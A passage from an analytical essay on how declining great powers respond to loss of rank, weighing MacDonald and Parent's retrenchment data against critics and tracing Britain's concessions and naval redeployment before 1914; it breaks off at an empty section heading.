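Even if every case were coded correctly, eighteen is a small number for estimating how declining powers usually behave. The 95 per cent confidence intervals below show this uncertainty by giving roughly the range of underlying rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. They use the standard Wilson method, which treats each case as an independent trial.

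| Result | Observed rate | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Retrenchment in 11 of 18 cases | 61% | 39–80% |
| Retrenchment in 15 of 18 cases | 83% | 61–94% |
| War in 1 of 18 cases | 6% | 1–26% |
| War in 4 of 18 cases | 22% | 9–45% |

Whether retrenchment is the usual response therefore depends on the four disputed cases. Without them, eleven of the eighteen powers retrenched, and a count at least that high would occur about 24 per cent of the time if each power were as likely to retrench as not. If all four count as retrenchment, the total is fifteen, and a count at least that high would occur only about 0.4 per cent of the time. The war figures are firmer, because even for the upper count, the whole interval is below half.

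The eighteen cases are all the declines since 1870 that meet the definition, so someone who only wants to describe the past has no larger population to estimate. But MacDonald and Parent use them to predict what the United States will do, so they have to allow for the possibility that the cases turned out as they did partly by chance.

The table understates the uncertainty because the cases are not independent. In the 2018 data, Britain is the declining power in six of the sixteen cases and Germany is the rising power in eight. Defense One suggests that the results may reflect British and German strategic habits as much as decline. The British government that pulled back in 1908 inherited institutions, an island position and an empire from the one that pulled back in 1872. When one fast-growing economy passes several others within a few decades, each one it passes also enters the data as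 a separate decline.

Nobody knows exactly how much information this overlap removes. If the eighteen cases carried only as much information as nine independent ones, the interval for the lower retrenchment count would widen to 31–85 per cent and the interval for four wars to 6–55 per cent, so the data would no longer rule out war in about half of declines.

The rate of war also depends heavily on which cases are counted. Graham Allison's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, from the Belfer Center, lists sixteen rivalries over five hundred years in which a major rising power threatened to displace a major ruling power, and twelve of them ended in war. By the same method, the interval for this 75 per cent rate is about 51–90 per cent. It does not overlap with the interval for four wars in eighteen cases, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

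Allison looks for dangerous rivalries and asks whether they ended in war, while MacDonald and Parent look for changes in rank, many of which involved no dangerous rivalry, and ask whether war came soon afterwards. Allison's method is likely to find more wars, since historians remember a rivalry partly because it led to one. Defense One also disputes some of his transitions. Britain and France lost ground to Germany after the Second World War, for example, but all three relied on the United States for their security. MacDonald and Parent's rule is less affected by hindsight, but it includes declines that few people would have expected to end in war.

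### The dispute over GDP

In *Correspondence* (Thompson, Haynes and colleagues, 2012), two critics challenged the 2011 article in the journal that had published it, and MacDonald and Parent replied. Zelikow objects to using GDP as the only measure of decline. He notes that one of the critics had already raised this objection, and he refers readers especially to Haynes's letter.

According to Zelikow, the authors answer that GDP is an objective measure, that the alternatives cannot be "generalized across time and space", and that their critics agree with the underlying argument anyway. The first point has some force, because anyone with the same figures can repeat the ranking, and a scholar who knows how a case turned out cannot easily add or drop it. But an objective measure can still measure the wrong thing, and the critics' agreement with the argument doesn't improve the data behind it.

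Zelikow mainly objects that people respond to what they believe about decline. Governments began to compile national accounts of this kind only in the 1930s, so no British minister in 1872 could have looked up his country's GDP rank. But ministers could see exports, tax receipts and the size of foreign armies, and GDP may be a reasonable substitute for those. MacDonald and Parent say that economic data probably correspond with crises. Zelikow doubts it, citing British gloom around the Boer War and American alarm over Sputnik and Berlin, and later over the attacks of September 2001 and Iraq. Even when GDP shows a decline, the date is open to question. The book dates Russia's to 1903, but Zelikow thinks 1904–05 would be just as good a date, since military defeat and revolution then made the decline plain to everyone.

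The book also has two fewer cases than the article, although both have the same authors and use much the same rule. So researchers using an objective measure still have to choose which data to use and which states to include.

Zelikow would have preferred an openly subjective dataset. He suggests searching the histories of the nine great powers for periods when each had a major debate about its relative decline, and recording which strategies its leaders considered or adopted. This would fit the question more closely, though he accepts that others would challenge the coding. Historians may also be more likely to notice a debate about decline when a dramatic change of policy followed it, so the data might miss governments that quietly carried on as before. Using both methods and comparing the results would be better than relying on either alone.

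### The missing American and Chinese declines

MacDonald and Parent write that the United States and China "have not experienced decline". For the United States, this is largely because their rule counts a decline only when a state falls in rank. The United States has had the largest economy of the nine powers since the 1870s and could lose share for decades without losing first place. The rule also doesn't count a fall if the state regains its rank within five years. Zelikow finds the American result hard to reconcile with histories of the 1970s, when Americans widely believed that their country was in decline.

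Zelikow describes three of the missing cases. During the Great Leap Forward of 1958–62, tens of millions of Chinese starved and Mao's drive for rapid industrialisation failed. China's power relative to the United States presumably fell, but its government became more aggressive. It completed its break with the Soviet Union, attacked India and eventually sent large numbers of troops to support North Vietnam. After the Cultural Revolution, when China had lost ground to the Soviet Union, the same government instead retrenched and sought a rapprochement with the United States.

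The American response in the 1970s was mixed. President Carter wanted to withdraw from South Korea but met resistance, and American policy in the Middle East became more active. By the end of the decade the United States was rearming and strengthening its military position in Western Europe, partly at the urging of West Germany's chancellor, Helmut Schmidt. Zelikow thinks the United States was mainly trying to bring its commitments and means back into balance, but he notes that people at the time did not consider this retrenchment.

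He still expects a dataset three times as large to support MacDonald and Parent, because it would contain many more examples of constructive retrenchment, alongside other kinds of behaviour. Such examples would support the claim that a declining power can pull back without disaster, but they would not show that most declining powers do so. Of the three examples he gives, one clearly fits the claim about frequency, one clearly contradicts it and one could count either way.

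### Two belligerent cases

Britain in 1946 and the Soviet Union in 1987 fit the book's theory worst. Ma reports that both were highly belligerent in decline. MacDonald and Parent point out that neither started a preventive war, but Ma replies that the two cases still show a tendency towards belligerence that the theory should explain.

The label looks odd because these governments went on to make some of the best-known retreats of the twentieth century. In 1947, Britain left India and told the United States that it could no longer support Greece and Turkey. The Soviet Union agreed in December 1987 to eliminate its intermediate-range missiles and had withdrawn its troops from Afghanistan by February 1989.

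The book's indicators may explain the puzzle. They cover military spending, military personnel, new alliances, and how many disputes a state joined, how many it started and how hostile they were. A state withdrawing from many places at once may get into many disputes as it leaves, so it can score high on disputes while reducing its commitments. Britain also joined the Korean War in 1950, within five years of its transition. If this reading is right, the two cases barely weaken the claim that declining powers retrench, but they do weaken the suggestion that retrenching powers stay out of conflict.

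### Whether war was a real option

Cases in which a declining power never considered fighting provide little evidence about how states choose between retrenchment and preventive war. The GDP rule is likely to include such cases, because the state that overtakes another in the ranking may not be the one its leaders fear. The clearest example is the Soviet Union in 1987. Its main rival, the United States, already had a larger economy, so another state must have overtaken it, presumably Japan. Soviet leaders had little reason to consider a preventive war against Japan over its growing GDP. Similarly, when Japan attacked Russia in 1904, its economy was much smaller than Russia's, so it could not have been the state that had just overtaken Russia.

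In other cases the overtaking state was a plausible enemy. Germany was the rising power in half of the sixteen cases, and by 1908 British governments were concentrating on it. But Ma concludes from the book's British cases that shifts in power also create potential partners and that a rising state need not be an enemy. This may benefit a declining power, but the absence of war with a potential partner is weak evidence against the preventive-war argument.

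Defense One argues that a state loses much more when it falls from first place than when it falls from third to fifth, because the leading state can set the rules that others live under. By the book's measure, the largest economy has lost its place only once since 1870, when the United States passed Britain in 1872. The review calls this the only peaceful transition of its kind in history. Using these data to predict how the United States will respond to China therefore means relying on one close precedent and on cases with lower stakes.

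Most of the precedents are also old. Ma points out that only three of the sixteen cases came after the Second World War and that all six of the book's case studies came before it. Nuclear weapons have since changed how destructive a preventive war would be and how much a declining power needs to fear invasion. MacDonald and Parent think these weapons make retrenchment easier by reducing the fear of invasion. Ma is less sure, because questions of survival become starker in a nuclear age and leaders who feel safe behind their own arsenal may take more risks.

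Measuring how often declining powers choose preventive war requires knowing in how many cases their leaders seriously considered it. Suppose that four of the eighteen declines ended in preventive war, and that leaders had considered such a war in only six. The rate would then be four in six among governments that faced the choice, compared with four in eighteen overall. The rate among such governments could also be much lower, since the recorded wars may not have been preventive and leaders may have considered and rejected war in many of the peaceful cases. The United States debated a preventive war between 1949 and 1954 and did not start one, which would support MacDonald and Parent, but their rule excludes the case. It also excludes Germany before 1914, which would count against them if fear of Russia's growth helped push German leaders into war.

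Ma makes a related criticism of the book's design. The book claims that declining powers tend to retrench and that the depth of their decline determines how they do so, but most of the evidence in its case studies concerns the second claim. All six states in those studies retrenched to some degree. Comparing them can show why one pulled back further than another, but explaining why declining powers retrench at all would also require studying states that fought or refused to adjust.

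## When declining powers pull back

MacDonald and Parent counted how often declining powers retrenched, but their counts don't explain why some states cut deeply and others barely changed course. Scholars have tried to explain the difference by the size of the decline, the state's strategic surroundings, whether another state can take over a region, and domestic politics.

### How far the state has fallen

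MacDonald and Parent give the most weight to the depth of decline. In their Belfer Center brief, they refer instead to the rate of decline, which is nearly equivalent if the loss is always measured over five years. They find that states that decline faster are more likely to cut military spending, drop risky commitments, rely on other states and avoid starting or escalating disputes.

Ma argues that a declining power usually begins at home, where it can trim its military budget, reorganise its forces, reform its institutions and move money into productive investment without other governments' consent. Abroad, it can redeploy troops, calm trouble spots, pass responsibilities to others and strengthen the places that matter most. These foreign measures depend on other governments and may mean giving up something valuable, so a state takes them only under pressure. A state in shallow decline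 should therefore prefer domestic measures, while one in deep decline should use both kinds. In the two medium declines the book studies, Russia in 1888 and France in 1893, the government started at home and then turned to foreign policy.

The alliance figures fit this account, since great powers in large declines signed about twice as many new agreements as the average great power. But the comparison is with all great powers, so it doesn't show that a deep decline produces more alliances than a shallow one. A treaty also doesn't necessarily reduce a declining power's burden. France signed pacts with Romania in 1926 and Yugoslavia in 1927, yet Ma reports that it could not build alliances strong enough to share the work of containing Germany.

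The book's two case studies of deep decline are France after 1925 and Russia after 1903, where the government refused to carry out thorough and lasting reforms at home. Depth should have had the strongest effect in these cases, but both states did less than the theory predicts. Depth also cannot explain why Britain retrenched further and more forcefully after 1908 than after 1872, since both declines were shallow.

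Perhaps the depth of a state's decline determines how much its government needs to cut, while other factors determine how much it can cut. That would fit the case studies better than the brief's claim that the rate of decline best predicts how far a state retrenches.

### GDP shares and the odds of winning

In Fearon's model, faster decline leads to war, but in MacDonald and Parent's data it leads to deeper cuts. Decline in Fearon's model concerns a state's chance of defeating one particular rival, while MacDonald and Parent measure the depth of decline by a state's loss of GDP share among all the great powers.

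An invented example can connect them. Suppose state A's chance of winning a war against state B equals A's share of their combined GDP. A starts with 30 per cent of the great powers' GDP and B with 25 per cent, so A's chance is 0.545. Five years count as one period, and the odds stay fixed after that. The other assumptions are the same as before.

| Change over five years | A's chance of winning afterwards | Left side of Fearon's condition (limit 0.11) | Result |
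|---|---|---|---|
| A falls to 27.5%, B rises to 28.3% | 0.493 | 0.102 | Peace |
| A falls to 25%, B rises to 31% | 0.446 | 0.144 | War |
| A falls to 25%, B rises to 26%, others gain the rest | 0.490 | 0.104 | Peace |

In the model, losing a few points of GDP share can therefore be enough to cause war if one rival makes most of the gains. A loses 5 points in each of the last two rows. MacDonald and Parent would call both declines deep, but only one leads to war.

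The example probably exaggerates the danger. Governments need years to turn economic output into weapons and trained soldiers, and a larger economy doesn't guarantee victory. Russia had the larger economy when it lost to Japan in 1904–05. Military odds can also change abruptly while GDP hardly moves, as when a rival acquires nuclear weapons. Silverstone (2003), in *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?*, notes that Iraq hardly challenged American superiority, yet American officials believed that an Iraqi bomb would make any future war much more damaging. Such a change is much closer to the shift in Fearon's model than the loss of a place in the GDP ranking.

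MacDonald and Parent's finding therefore does not refute the bargaining model. It counts more directly against Copeland's view that states act more harshly the further they expect to decline. But this evidence is indirect, because Copeland's argument is about leaders' expectations, and MacDonald and Parent measure what happened to the economy afterwards.

### Four conditions

MacDonald and Parent add four structural conditions that can speed up or delay retrenchment. MacDonald and Parent (2024), in *The Dynamics of US Retrenchment in the Middle East*, define them as follows:

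- Allies are available when local powers are willing and able to contain a rising state, so the declining power can hand them some of the work.
- Commitments are independent when leaving one place does not endanger the others. A government that fears falling dominoes will try to hold on everywhere.
- The conquest calculus favours defence when rivals would find it hard to seize what the declining power leaves behind.
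- A low-ranked power has more reason to act quickly, because further decline could cost it its place among the great powers. The leading state and its main rival are used to thinking of themselves as strong, so Ma adds that they tend to play down their decline and put off cuts.

These conditions help explain why Britain pulled back more after 1908. It ranked lower than in the 1870s and had more potential allies, and its leaders no longer thought a retreat in a distant colony would damage the rest of the empire. They also worried less about invasion, since Britain is an island.

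That last point shows that the conquest calculus is ambiguous. Ma describes it as the fear of an attack on the homeland, but in their 2024 article MacDonald and Parent ask whether an aggressor could exploit a gap in a distant region. An island state might be safe at home but have a vulnerable land frontier in its empire, so a researcher could code the same case as safe or vulnerable.

The conquest calculus also affects the choice between retrenchment and war. If defence has the advantage, retrenchment can be safer because a rival gains less from a withdrawal, and preventive war can be less attractive because the declining power would gain less by attacking first.

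### What lies behind the 100 per cent

MacDonald and Parent say that each of the four conditions predicts retrenchment poorly alone, but that together they explain a good deal of it. Great powers with none, one or two favourable conditions retrenched in 44 to 67 per cent of cases, and those with three or four retrenched in every case.

The 2024 article gives these results only as percentages, but it cites the 2018 book, whose sixteen cases allow a rough estimate of the group sizes. With at most sixteen cases, a retrenchment rate that rounds to 44 per cent means either four of nine or seven of sixteen. The group cannot include all sixteen, because some cases had three or four favourable conditions and so belong to the other group. It therefore has nine cases, which leaves seven for the other. Six of nine is 67 per cent, so the range probably reflects a strict and a loose count of the same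 nine cases, like the range in the 2011 brief.

| Favourable conditions | Retrenched (inferred) | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None to two, strict count | 4 of 9 | 19–73% |
| None to two, loose count | 6 of 9 | 35–88% |
| Three or four | 7 of 7 | 65–100% |

The range might instead combine separate groups, such as powers with one favourable condition and powers with two. One of those groups would still have to contain nine cases and another at least three, so the perfect record would be based on at most four cases.

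Even with seven cases, the difference could be due to chance. If the conditions had no effect, the chance that all seven powers in the favourable group retrenched would be about 3 per cent under the strict count and 15 per cent under the loose one. These figures assume that MacDonald and Parent set the dividing line between two and three conditions before they saw the results. If they tried several lines, a clean split is weaker evidence. The coding also leaves room for judgement, and a scholar who knows that a state retrenched may be more likely to code its allies as capable.

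Around half of the powers in the less favourable group still retrenched, so a declining power doesn't need most of the conditions to pull back.

### Applying the conditions to the Middle East

In 2024 MacDonald and Parent used the four conditions to judge whether the United States would retrench in the Middle East, and they thought three of them favoured it. The United States had more than 250,000 troops in the region at the height of the war on terrorism and about a tenth as many when they wrote.

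For allies, they point to Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and several smaller Gulf states. They admit that most of these states built their armies to protect the homeland or the regime, that the states often quarrel with one another, and that some may start conflicts of their own. They cite Saudi Arabia's intervention in Yemen as one example. Relying on allies also costs money. American assistance to the Middle East and North Africa was about $7.6 billion in fiscal year 2023.

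MacDonald and Parent regard American commitments in the region as largely independent. A revival of the Islamic State, for instance, would not stop the United States from trying to deny Iran a nuclear weapon. Their critics fear that Iran would exploit an American withdrawal to threaten oil shipments, arm its proxies and build a bomb, which would link all these interests. MacDonald and Parent reply that a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz would be hard to sustain and that most armed groups depend mostly on local support.

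On the conquest calculus, they note that the region's last coerced transfer of territory was in 1922 and that about one minor land grab per decade has occurred over the past fifty years. They also write that thirty years had passed since the last major invasion. This leaves out the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, presumably because they mean invasions by states in the region. The United States overthrew the Iraqi government within weeks but struggled to control the country afterwards, so the case shows that defence was weak against invasion but strong against occupation.

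Relative rank is the only condition that weighs against American retrenchment, because the United States is still at or near the top and has the resources to delay. MacDonald and Parent still expect little delay, citing the cost of past wars, less need for Middle Eastern oil and agreement between the political parties about China. The cost of past wars and the agreement about China affect retrenchment largely through domestic politics, although MacDonald and Parent's theory is mainly structural.

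This application is more useful as a checklist than as a test, because most of the withdrawal had already taken place and the historical percentages describe retrenchment by a state as a whole rather than in one region. MacDonald and Parent say they would expect the United States to return if allies collapsed, commitments became linked and attack became easier while Iran was trying to dominate the region.

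### A state that can take over

States often withdraw from one region while staying in another, which a theory about the whole state cannot easily explain. Haynes (2012), in *Decline and Devotion*, argues that a declining power leaves a region voluntarily only if a successor state can take over its vital responsibilities there. The successor must share roughly the same view of threats and have the military strength to keep order. How much the declining power hands over then depends on how important the region is to it.

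*Decline and Devolution* (Haynes 2014) uses the same two factors to predict when a withdrawal starts and how fast it proceeds. According to Parent's summary in *Retrenchment and Regional Tradeoffs*, a declining power starts to withdraw earlier where a compatible successor exists, and withdraws faster where the region matters less. Together these rules give four patterns of withdrawal.

| | Less important region | More important region |
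|---|---|---|
| Strong successor | Starts early, leaves quickly | Starts early, leaves gradually |
| Weak successor | Starts late, leaves quickly | Starts late, leaves slowly if at all |

In the 2014 article, Haynes tests the theory on Britain's different regional policies before the First World War. The design is good because Britain's depth of decline and political system were the same for every region, so neither can explain why it left some places sooner than others. If the theory is right, Britain should have relied on the United States in the Western Hemisphere and Japan in the Far East, while keeping responsibility for India, which no friendly power could have defended in its place.

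The 2012 dissertation also covers American strategy under the Nixon doctrine, Britain's withdrawal from east of Suez after the Second World War, and the Soviet withdrawal from Eastern Europe under Gorbachev. Haynes concludes that his theory explains military retrenchment better than the alternatives he considers.

The Soviet case looks the hardest to reconcile with the theory. The communist governments that might have preserved the Soviet order fell in 1989, and no other state preserved it in their place. One could argue that Gorbachev no longer saw the West as a serious threat and so could accept a different order in the region. But if a former rival can count as a successor once the declining power's views have changed, it is hard to find a withdrawal that would contradict the theory.

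*Security With Solvency* (2019), a dissertation on American retrenchment, describes three ways for a great power to get out of a commitment. It can hand the responsibility to a like-minded ally, reach a rapprochement with a rival, or abandon the commitment whatever the consequences. Only the first clearly involves a successor, so if states use the other two, Haynes's "only" is too strong. One of the dissertation's cases is the American withdrawal from Southeast Asia between 1969 and 1975. The United States meant South Vietnam to defend itself, but South Vietnam, though it shared America's view of the threat, was too weak to meet it and collapsed in 1975. A government that badly wants to leave may convince itself that its successor is ready.

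Haynes's theory can also be reconciled with MacDonald and Parent's finding that available allies alone are a poor predictor of retrenchment, because they measure different things. If a state moves ten warships from a region with a good successor to one without, Haynes records a withdrawal from the first region, but MacDonald and Parent would not count the move as retrenchment because the total cost of the state's foreign policy hasn't changed. Parent has "qualms about the nitty-gritty" of Haynes's work but considers it real progress.

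### Parties, lobbies and bureaucracies

Domestic politics might prevent retrenchment even when international conditions favour it. MacDonald and Parent conclude from the eighteen cases in their 2011 article that earlier scholars overstated how much democracies, bureaucracies and interest groups hold back retrenchment.

The similar rates of retrenchment among democracies and autocracies only weakly support this. If there were nine democracies and nine autocracies, and every democracy retrenched, a standard test would detect a difference at the usual 5 per cent level only if four or fewer of the autocracies (44 per cent) did so.

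Ma reports in the case studies that during both British declines, the two main parties understood the situation in almost the same way and followed very similar policies. This is good evidence that party competition didn't block retrenchment in Britain. It is weaker evidence about lobbies and bureaucracies, since these can influence whichever party is in office. MacDonald and Parent argue that vested interests are too scattered to keep up political pressure for long, and that international decline also affects these groups directly.

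MacDonald and Parent return to domestic factors in their book to explain how well retrenchment worked. Russia had more success abroad than at home after 1888, and the opposite was true of France after 1893, which they attribute to differences in political culture. Zelikow quotes their judgement that "new circumstances and old leadership" kept Russia's later reforms from going far enough or lasting. Domestic politics may therefore matter less for whether a state retrenches than for what it manages to carry out.

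### Democracies and preventive war

In *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, Schweller makes the stronger claim that no democracy has ever started a preventive war against a rising challenger. He argues that declining democracies have instead chosen accommodation, defensive alliances or internal balancing (building up their own strength), depending on whether the challenger is a democracy.

Silverstone describes two mechanisms behind this claim. First, voters dislike paying for wars, especially when nobody has attacked them and the only justification is a forecast. A leader who starts such a war also cannot prove that waiting would have been worse. Second, citizens of a democracy may find it morally wrong to kill large numbers of people on the assumption that their own future safety requires it. President Truman appealed to this feeling when he called preventive war "the weapon of dictators".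 In 1950 he dismissed the head of the Air War College, who had publicly argued for one.

Schweller's claim and MacDonald and Parent's claim can both be right, because a state that does not retrench does not necessarily go to war. The following invented figures for twenty declining powers fit both claims.

| Response | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Retrenches | 7 | 7 |
| Carries on as before or arms | 3 | 1 |
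| Starts a preventive war | 0 | 2 |

They do conflict over Schweller's further claim that preventive war has been the "preferred response" of declining authoritarian leaders. If most such leaders had chosen war, autocracies could hardly have retrenched as often as democracies, unless many did both. Of the eight declines Ma names, three were Russian or Soviet, and none led to a preventive war by the declining state. Schweller acknowledges in a note that autocracies do not always attack, citing France, which stayed out of the 1866 war between Austria and Prussia.

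The difference also comes from how the scholars chose their cases. According to Silverstone, Schweller points out that every great power that started a preventive war, from Sparta to Nazi Germany when it attacked the Soviet Union, was nondemocratic. But for most of that period nearly all great powers were nondemocratic. If 85 per cent of declining great powers had been autocracies and regime type made no difference, there would still be about a 20 per cent chance that autocracies started all of ten preventive wars. MacDonald and Parent start from declines rather than wars, which is the better way to find out how a declining autocracy is likely to behave, but their selection rule omits Germany before 1914.

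Weakness can also explain some cases of democratic restraint. France did not use force when Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936, and Schweller discusses this as a case of a democracy declining to fight a preventive war. He also cites the historian Stephen Schuker, who argues that Germany was already far stronger than France and Britain combined. If Schuker is right, an authoritarian France might have held back too.

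Silverstone wrote just before the 2003 American invasion of Iraq and treated the case as a test of the argument. In Congress, 77 per cent of the Senate and 69 per cent of the House had voted to authorise force. He found principled opposition to preventive war, but mainly among political liberals, many of whom supported the war anyway because they connected Iraq with future terrorist attacks.

Schweller says in a note that democratic opinion and institutions discourage preventive war against strong opponents but not weak ones, so the Iraq war does not directly contradict him. It does weaken the moral half of his explanation, because killing people on the basis of a forecast is no less wrong when their country is weak. His argument about the burdens of war holds up better, since voters expect a war against a weak state to be less burdensome. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 raises a similar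 difficulty, though Israel was not a great power. Levy uses it as an example of a war in which the preventive motive may have been necessary but other conditions were necessary too, so calling it simply a preventive war would be misleading.

An average across all challengers could still hide an effect of regime type on retrenchment. A democracy can reduce its costs by accommodating a democratic rival, as Britain did with the United States, but arming against an authoritarian rival increases them and is not retrenchment by MacDonald and Parent's definition. A proper test would therefore have to divide the cases by the regimes of both states, and sixteen cases would leave an average of four in each group.

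## How Britain, France, Russia and the United States cut back

Between 1895 and 1907 Britain gave way to the United States in the Americas, allied itself with Japan, settled its colonial quarrels with France and Russia, and brought much of its fleet home. Statistical studies reduce such a period to a few figures for spending, soldiers, alliances and disputes. Ministers' letters and memoranda also show what they thought was happening to their country and whether they ever considered going to war instead.

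### What British ministers knew

Around 1850 the Royal Navy had more than 100 ships on foreign stations and only 35 in home waters, according to Providence's *Dominance to Dilemma* (2025). Britain still had a third of the world's manufacturing capacity in 1875, but by 1905 its share had fallen by about half.

In *The Weary Titan*, Friedberg argues that Britain's rulers failed to understand the first signs that the country's industrial, financial, naval and military power was eroding. *Our Brothers Across the Ocean* (Adams 2002), a thesis based largely on ministers' papers, finds that they were more aware of the decline from November 1900, when Lord Lansdowne became foreign secretary in a Cabinet reshuffle. By then the early stages of the Boer War had revealed how badly prepared the army was. Both accounts can be right if ministers needed a military shock to notice an economic change that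 was already decades old.

Britain's decline was easiest to see in the number of warships. In December 1900 Lord Selborne, the new First Lord of the Admiralty, told the chancellor of the exchequer that the British navy must at least equal those of France and Russia combined. He did not count the fast-growing fleets of Germany, Japan and the United States. Nine months later he wrote that Britain could not keep up this "two-power standard" if the United States put all its resources into its navy. British naval policy therefore depended on not fighting the Americans.

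The United States overtook Britain in GDP in 1872, but Britain made its large concessions a quarter of a century later, when the Americans were spending their wealth on warships. This supports Zelikow's complaint that GDP doesn't capture what leaders believe, because British ministers were judging power by fleets.

### Venezuela and the canal

In 1895 the United States took Venezuela's side in its border dispute with British Guiana. Richard Olney, the secretary of state, demanded arbitration and declared his country "practically sovereign on this continent". Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, took months to reply, then rejected the demand. In December President Cleveland sent Congress a message that indirectly threatened war, and Salisbury accepted arbitration.

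The United States got the arbitration it wanted in the border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana, but in 1899 the tribunal awarded most of the disputed land to British Guiana. Gilpin is therefore only partly right to cite the border as one settled in accordance with American wishes. Britain had conceded that the United States could intervene in such a dispute, and it lost little territory by doing so.

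A canal across Central America mattered more. Under a treaty of 1850, Britain and the United States could build one only together, and neither could fortify it. The Americans lost patience during their war with Spain in 1898, when the battleship *Oregon* took two months to sail from San Francisco around South America to the Caribbean. A canal would let the United States combine its Atlantic and Pacific squadrons quickly. The Admiralty advised that a canal was not in Britain's interest, whoever built it.

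In February 1900, Salisbury's government gave way and signed a treaty that let the United States build and run a canal alone, as long as the canal stayed neutral and open to all ships in wartime. Salisbury told Queen Victoria that if Britain had refused, the Americans might have abandoned the old treaty altogether.

The US Senate then amended the new treaty so that American forces could take whatever measures they thought necessary for their country's defence. Britain's ambassador in Washington advised the Cabinet to accept, but the Cabinet refused. Lansdowne was unsure that the amendments would do any practical harm. He objected mainly to the way the Senate had made them. He told the ambassador that they had been "thrown down upon the floor" for Britain to pick up. But he left room for more talks, which ended in November 1901 with a treaty that no longer banned fortifications.

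Adams concludes from such episodes that Lansdowne judged each dispute separately and gauged how strongly Americans felt before settling on a policy. He would not sacrifice a vital interest, but he considered few British interests in the Americas vital. The canal was the kind of concession that Fearon identifies as dangerous, because it made the rival stronger. Britain could safely make it only because it had largely stopped planning to contest the region.

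### Canada bears the cost

Canada wanted Britain to discuss the canal only alongside the disputed Alaskan boundary, which would have given Canada something to bargain with, but the British government disregarded this. A joint commission failed to settle the boundary in 1899, and in October 1903 a tribunal decided mostly for the United States. Lord Alverstone, the tribunal's British member, voted with the three Americans against the two Canadians.

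The thesis *Surrendering supremacy in the Western Hemisphere* dates the start of Anglo-American friendship to the canal treaty and the Alaska settlement. British ministers had hoped that the United States would become an unofficial partner around the world, but Adams finds no joint policy even in the Far East, where the two countries' interests broadly coincided. Accommodation did not gain Britain an ally, but it removed a possible enemy, which helped its overstretched navy a great deal.

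Military withdrawal followed the diplomacy. In November 1903 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which Balfour had set up to plan for the whole empire, decided to keep garrisons in Bermuda, Jamaica and St Lucia strong enough to discourage European raiders, but not to reinforce them against an American invasion. The next year it agreed to gradually reduce the last British garrisons in Canada, at Halifax and Esquimalt. Lord Roberts, the army's commander-in-chief, and the director of military operations protested in a secret addendum that Britain should be able to hold Halifax in a war with the United States. The committee went ahead, and Canada took over both places in 1905.

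Admiral Sir John Fisher wanted to go further. He told Selborne that Britain could not escape a humiliating defeat in such a war and that he would not spend "one man or one pound" on defending Canada. When others suggested stationing submarines at Halifax to reassure the Canadians, Fisher objected that the Americans would see them as a threat. The American Conservative's *Paul Ryan’s Bad History and Worse Foreign Policy*, which draws on Friedberg's book, also reports that British leaders considered American naval supremacy in the western Atlantic inevitable.

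In Haynes's sense of the term, the United States was a good successor state for the Caribbean, where it could keep European rivals out. It was a poor one for Canada because only the United States was likely to attack Canada, so Britain was relying on American good intentions there.

Britain had less success getting its colonies to pay for the navy. In February 1902 Hugh Arnold-Forster, a junior Admiralty minister, proposed annual contributions of £300,000 each from Canada and Australia and £100,000 each from New Zealand and South Africa, or £800,000 in all. Canada offered nothing at that year's colonial conference, although it extended its tariff preference for British goods. The Canadian government could argue that nobody was threatening its borders, and Britain's own policy of friendship with the United States strengthened that argument.

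### Partners in Asia and Europe

The 1902 alliance with Japan eased the strain on British ships in the Far East and saved money in peacetime, but it could have become very expensive if it had drawn Britain into a war. As war between Russia and Japan approached in late 1903, the Committee of Imperial Defence worried that this might happen and that Russia might threaten India. Lansdowne wanted to help Japan, but his Cabinet colleagues overwhelmingly refused, and Britain stayed out of the war.

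The agreements with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907 reduced the risk of war with the two countries whose navies Britain had used to decide the size of its own. Japan had destroyed much of the Russian fleet before the second agreement. Like Gilpin, older histories treat Germany, and especially its battle fleet, as the main reason for Britain's change of policy. The papers that Adams quotes suggest that British concern about Germany grew more gradually. Selborne left Germany out of his calculation in 1900, and he did not admit until April 1902 that he had not realised how intensely Germans hated Britain. Lansdowne still thought that if Britain fought France and Russia, Germany would probably profit from Britain's difficulties without joining in. Concern about Germany helps explain the later agreements better than it does the first concessions to the United States.

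In May 1903 Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary, began a campaign for tariffs that would bind the empire into a trading bloc. In Gilpin's terms, he was trying to increase Britain's resources instead of reducing its commitments. The campaign split the Cabinet between free traders and tariff reformers and nearly brought down the government, and Chamberlain resigned in September. Domestic politics obstructed this plan for economic renewal much more than it obstructed retrenchment, since the same Cabinet gave up positions in the Americas without a comparable revolt.

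### Bringing the fleet home

Fisher became First Sea Lord, the navy's professional head, in October 1904. According to McLay, Fisher's reforms included redistributing the fleets, introducing the new *Dreadnought* class of battleship, and keeping partial crews on reserve ships, which let the navy retire obsolete vessels. The navy could thus keep more ships ready for war near home while paying for fewer old ones overseas.

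These changes saved money. Naval budgets for the three fiscal years from 1906–07 were on average about 15 per cent below the 1904–05 budget. The cuts meet even a strict test of retrenchment, because spending fell outright instead of growing more slowly than in other countries.

The saving didn't last. The Liberals had won power in 1906 under a slogan that began with "peace" and "retrenchment", as quoted in Johnson's *Peace and Retrenchment*, but Germany was now building dreadnoughts too. In 1909 the demand for more battleships coincided with a large expansion of welfare, and Farr's *First Lord of the Admiralty* describes a crisis in both Cabinet and Parliament. A costly naval race followed.

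This complicates MacDonald and Parent's British case of 1908. The treaties with the United States and Japan, the agreements with France and Russia, the Canadian withdrawals and the naval savings all began before that year. Naval spending rose afterward, although Britain continued to rely on partners. In 1912 it moved battleships home from the Mediterranean while France concentrated its fleet there. In the five years after the transition, then, Britain shifted some burdens while arming heavily. The earlier cuts count as a response to decline only if ministers were reacting to something other than the fall in GDP rank that defines the case.

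The return of the fleet also casts doubt on the claim that Britain's leaders worried less about invasion because Britain is an island. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, a review of work by the historian David Morgan-Owen, describes growing fear of invasion in the decade before 1914. The main fleet stayed in the Channel and the North Sea partly to guard the coast while the army's expeditionary force was abroad. If Morgan-Owen is right, Britain pulled ships back because it felt less secure at home, and the conquest calculus was less favourable than MacDonald and Parent's coding implies.

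### Whether they weighed war

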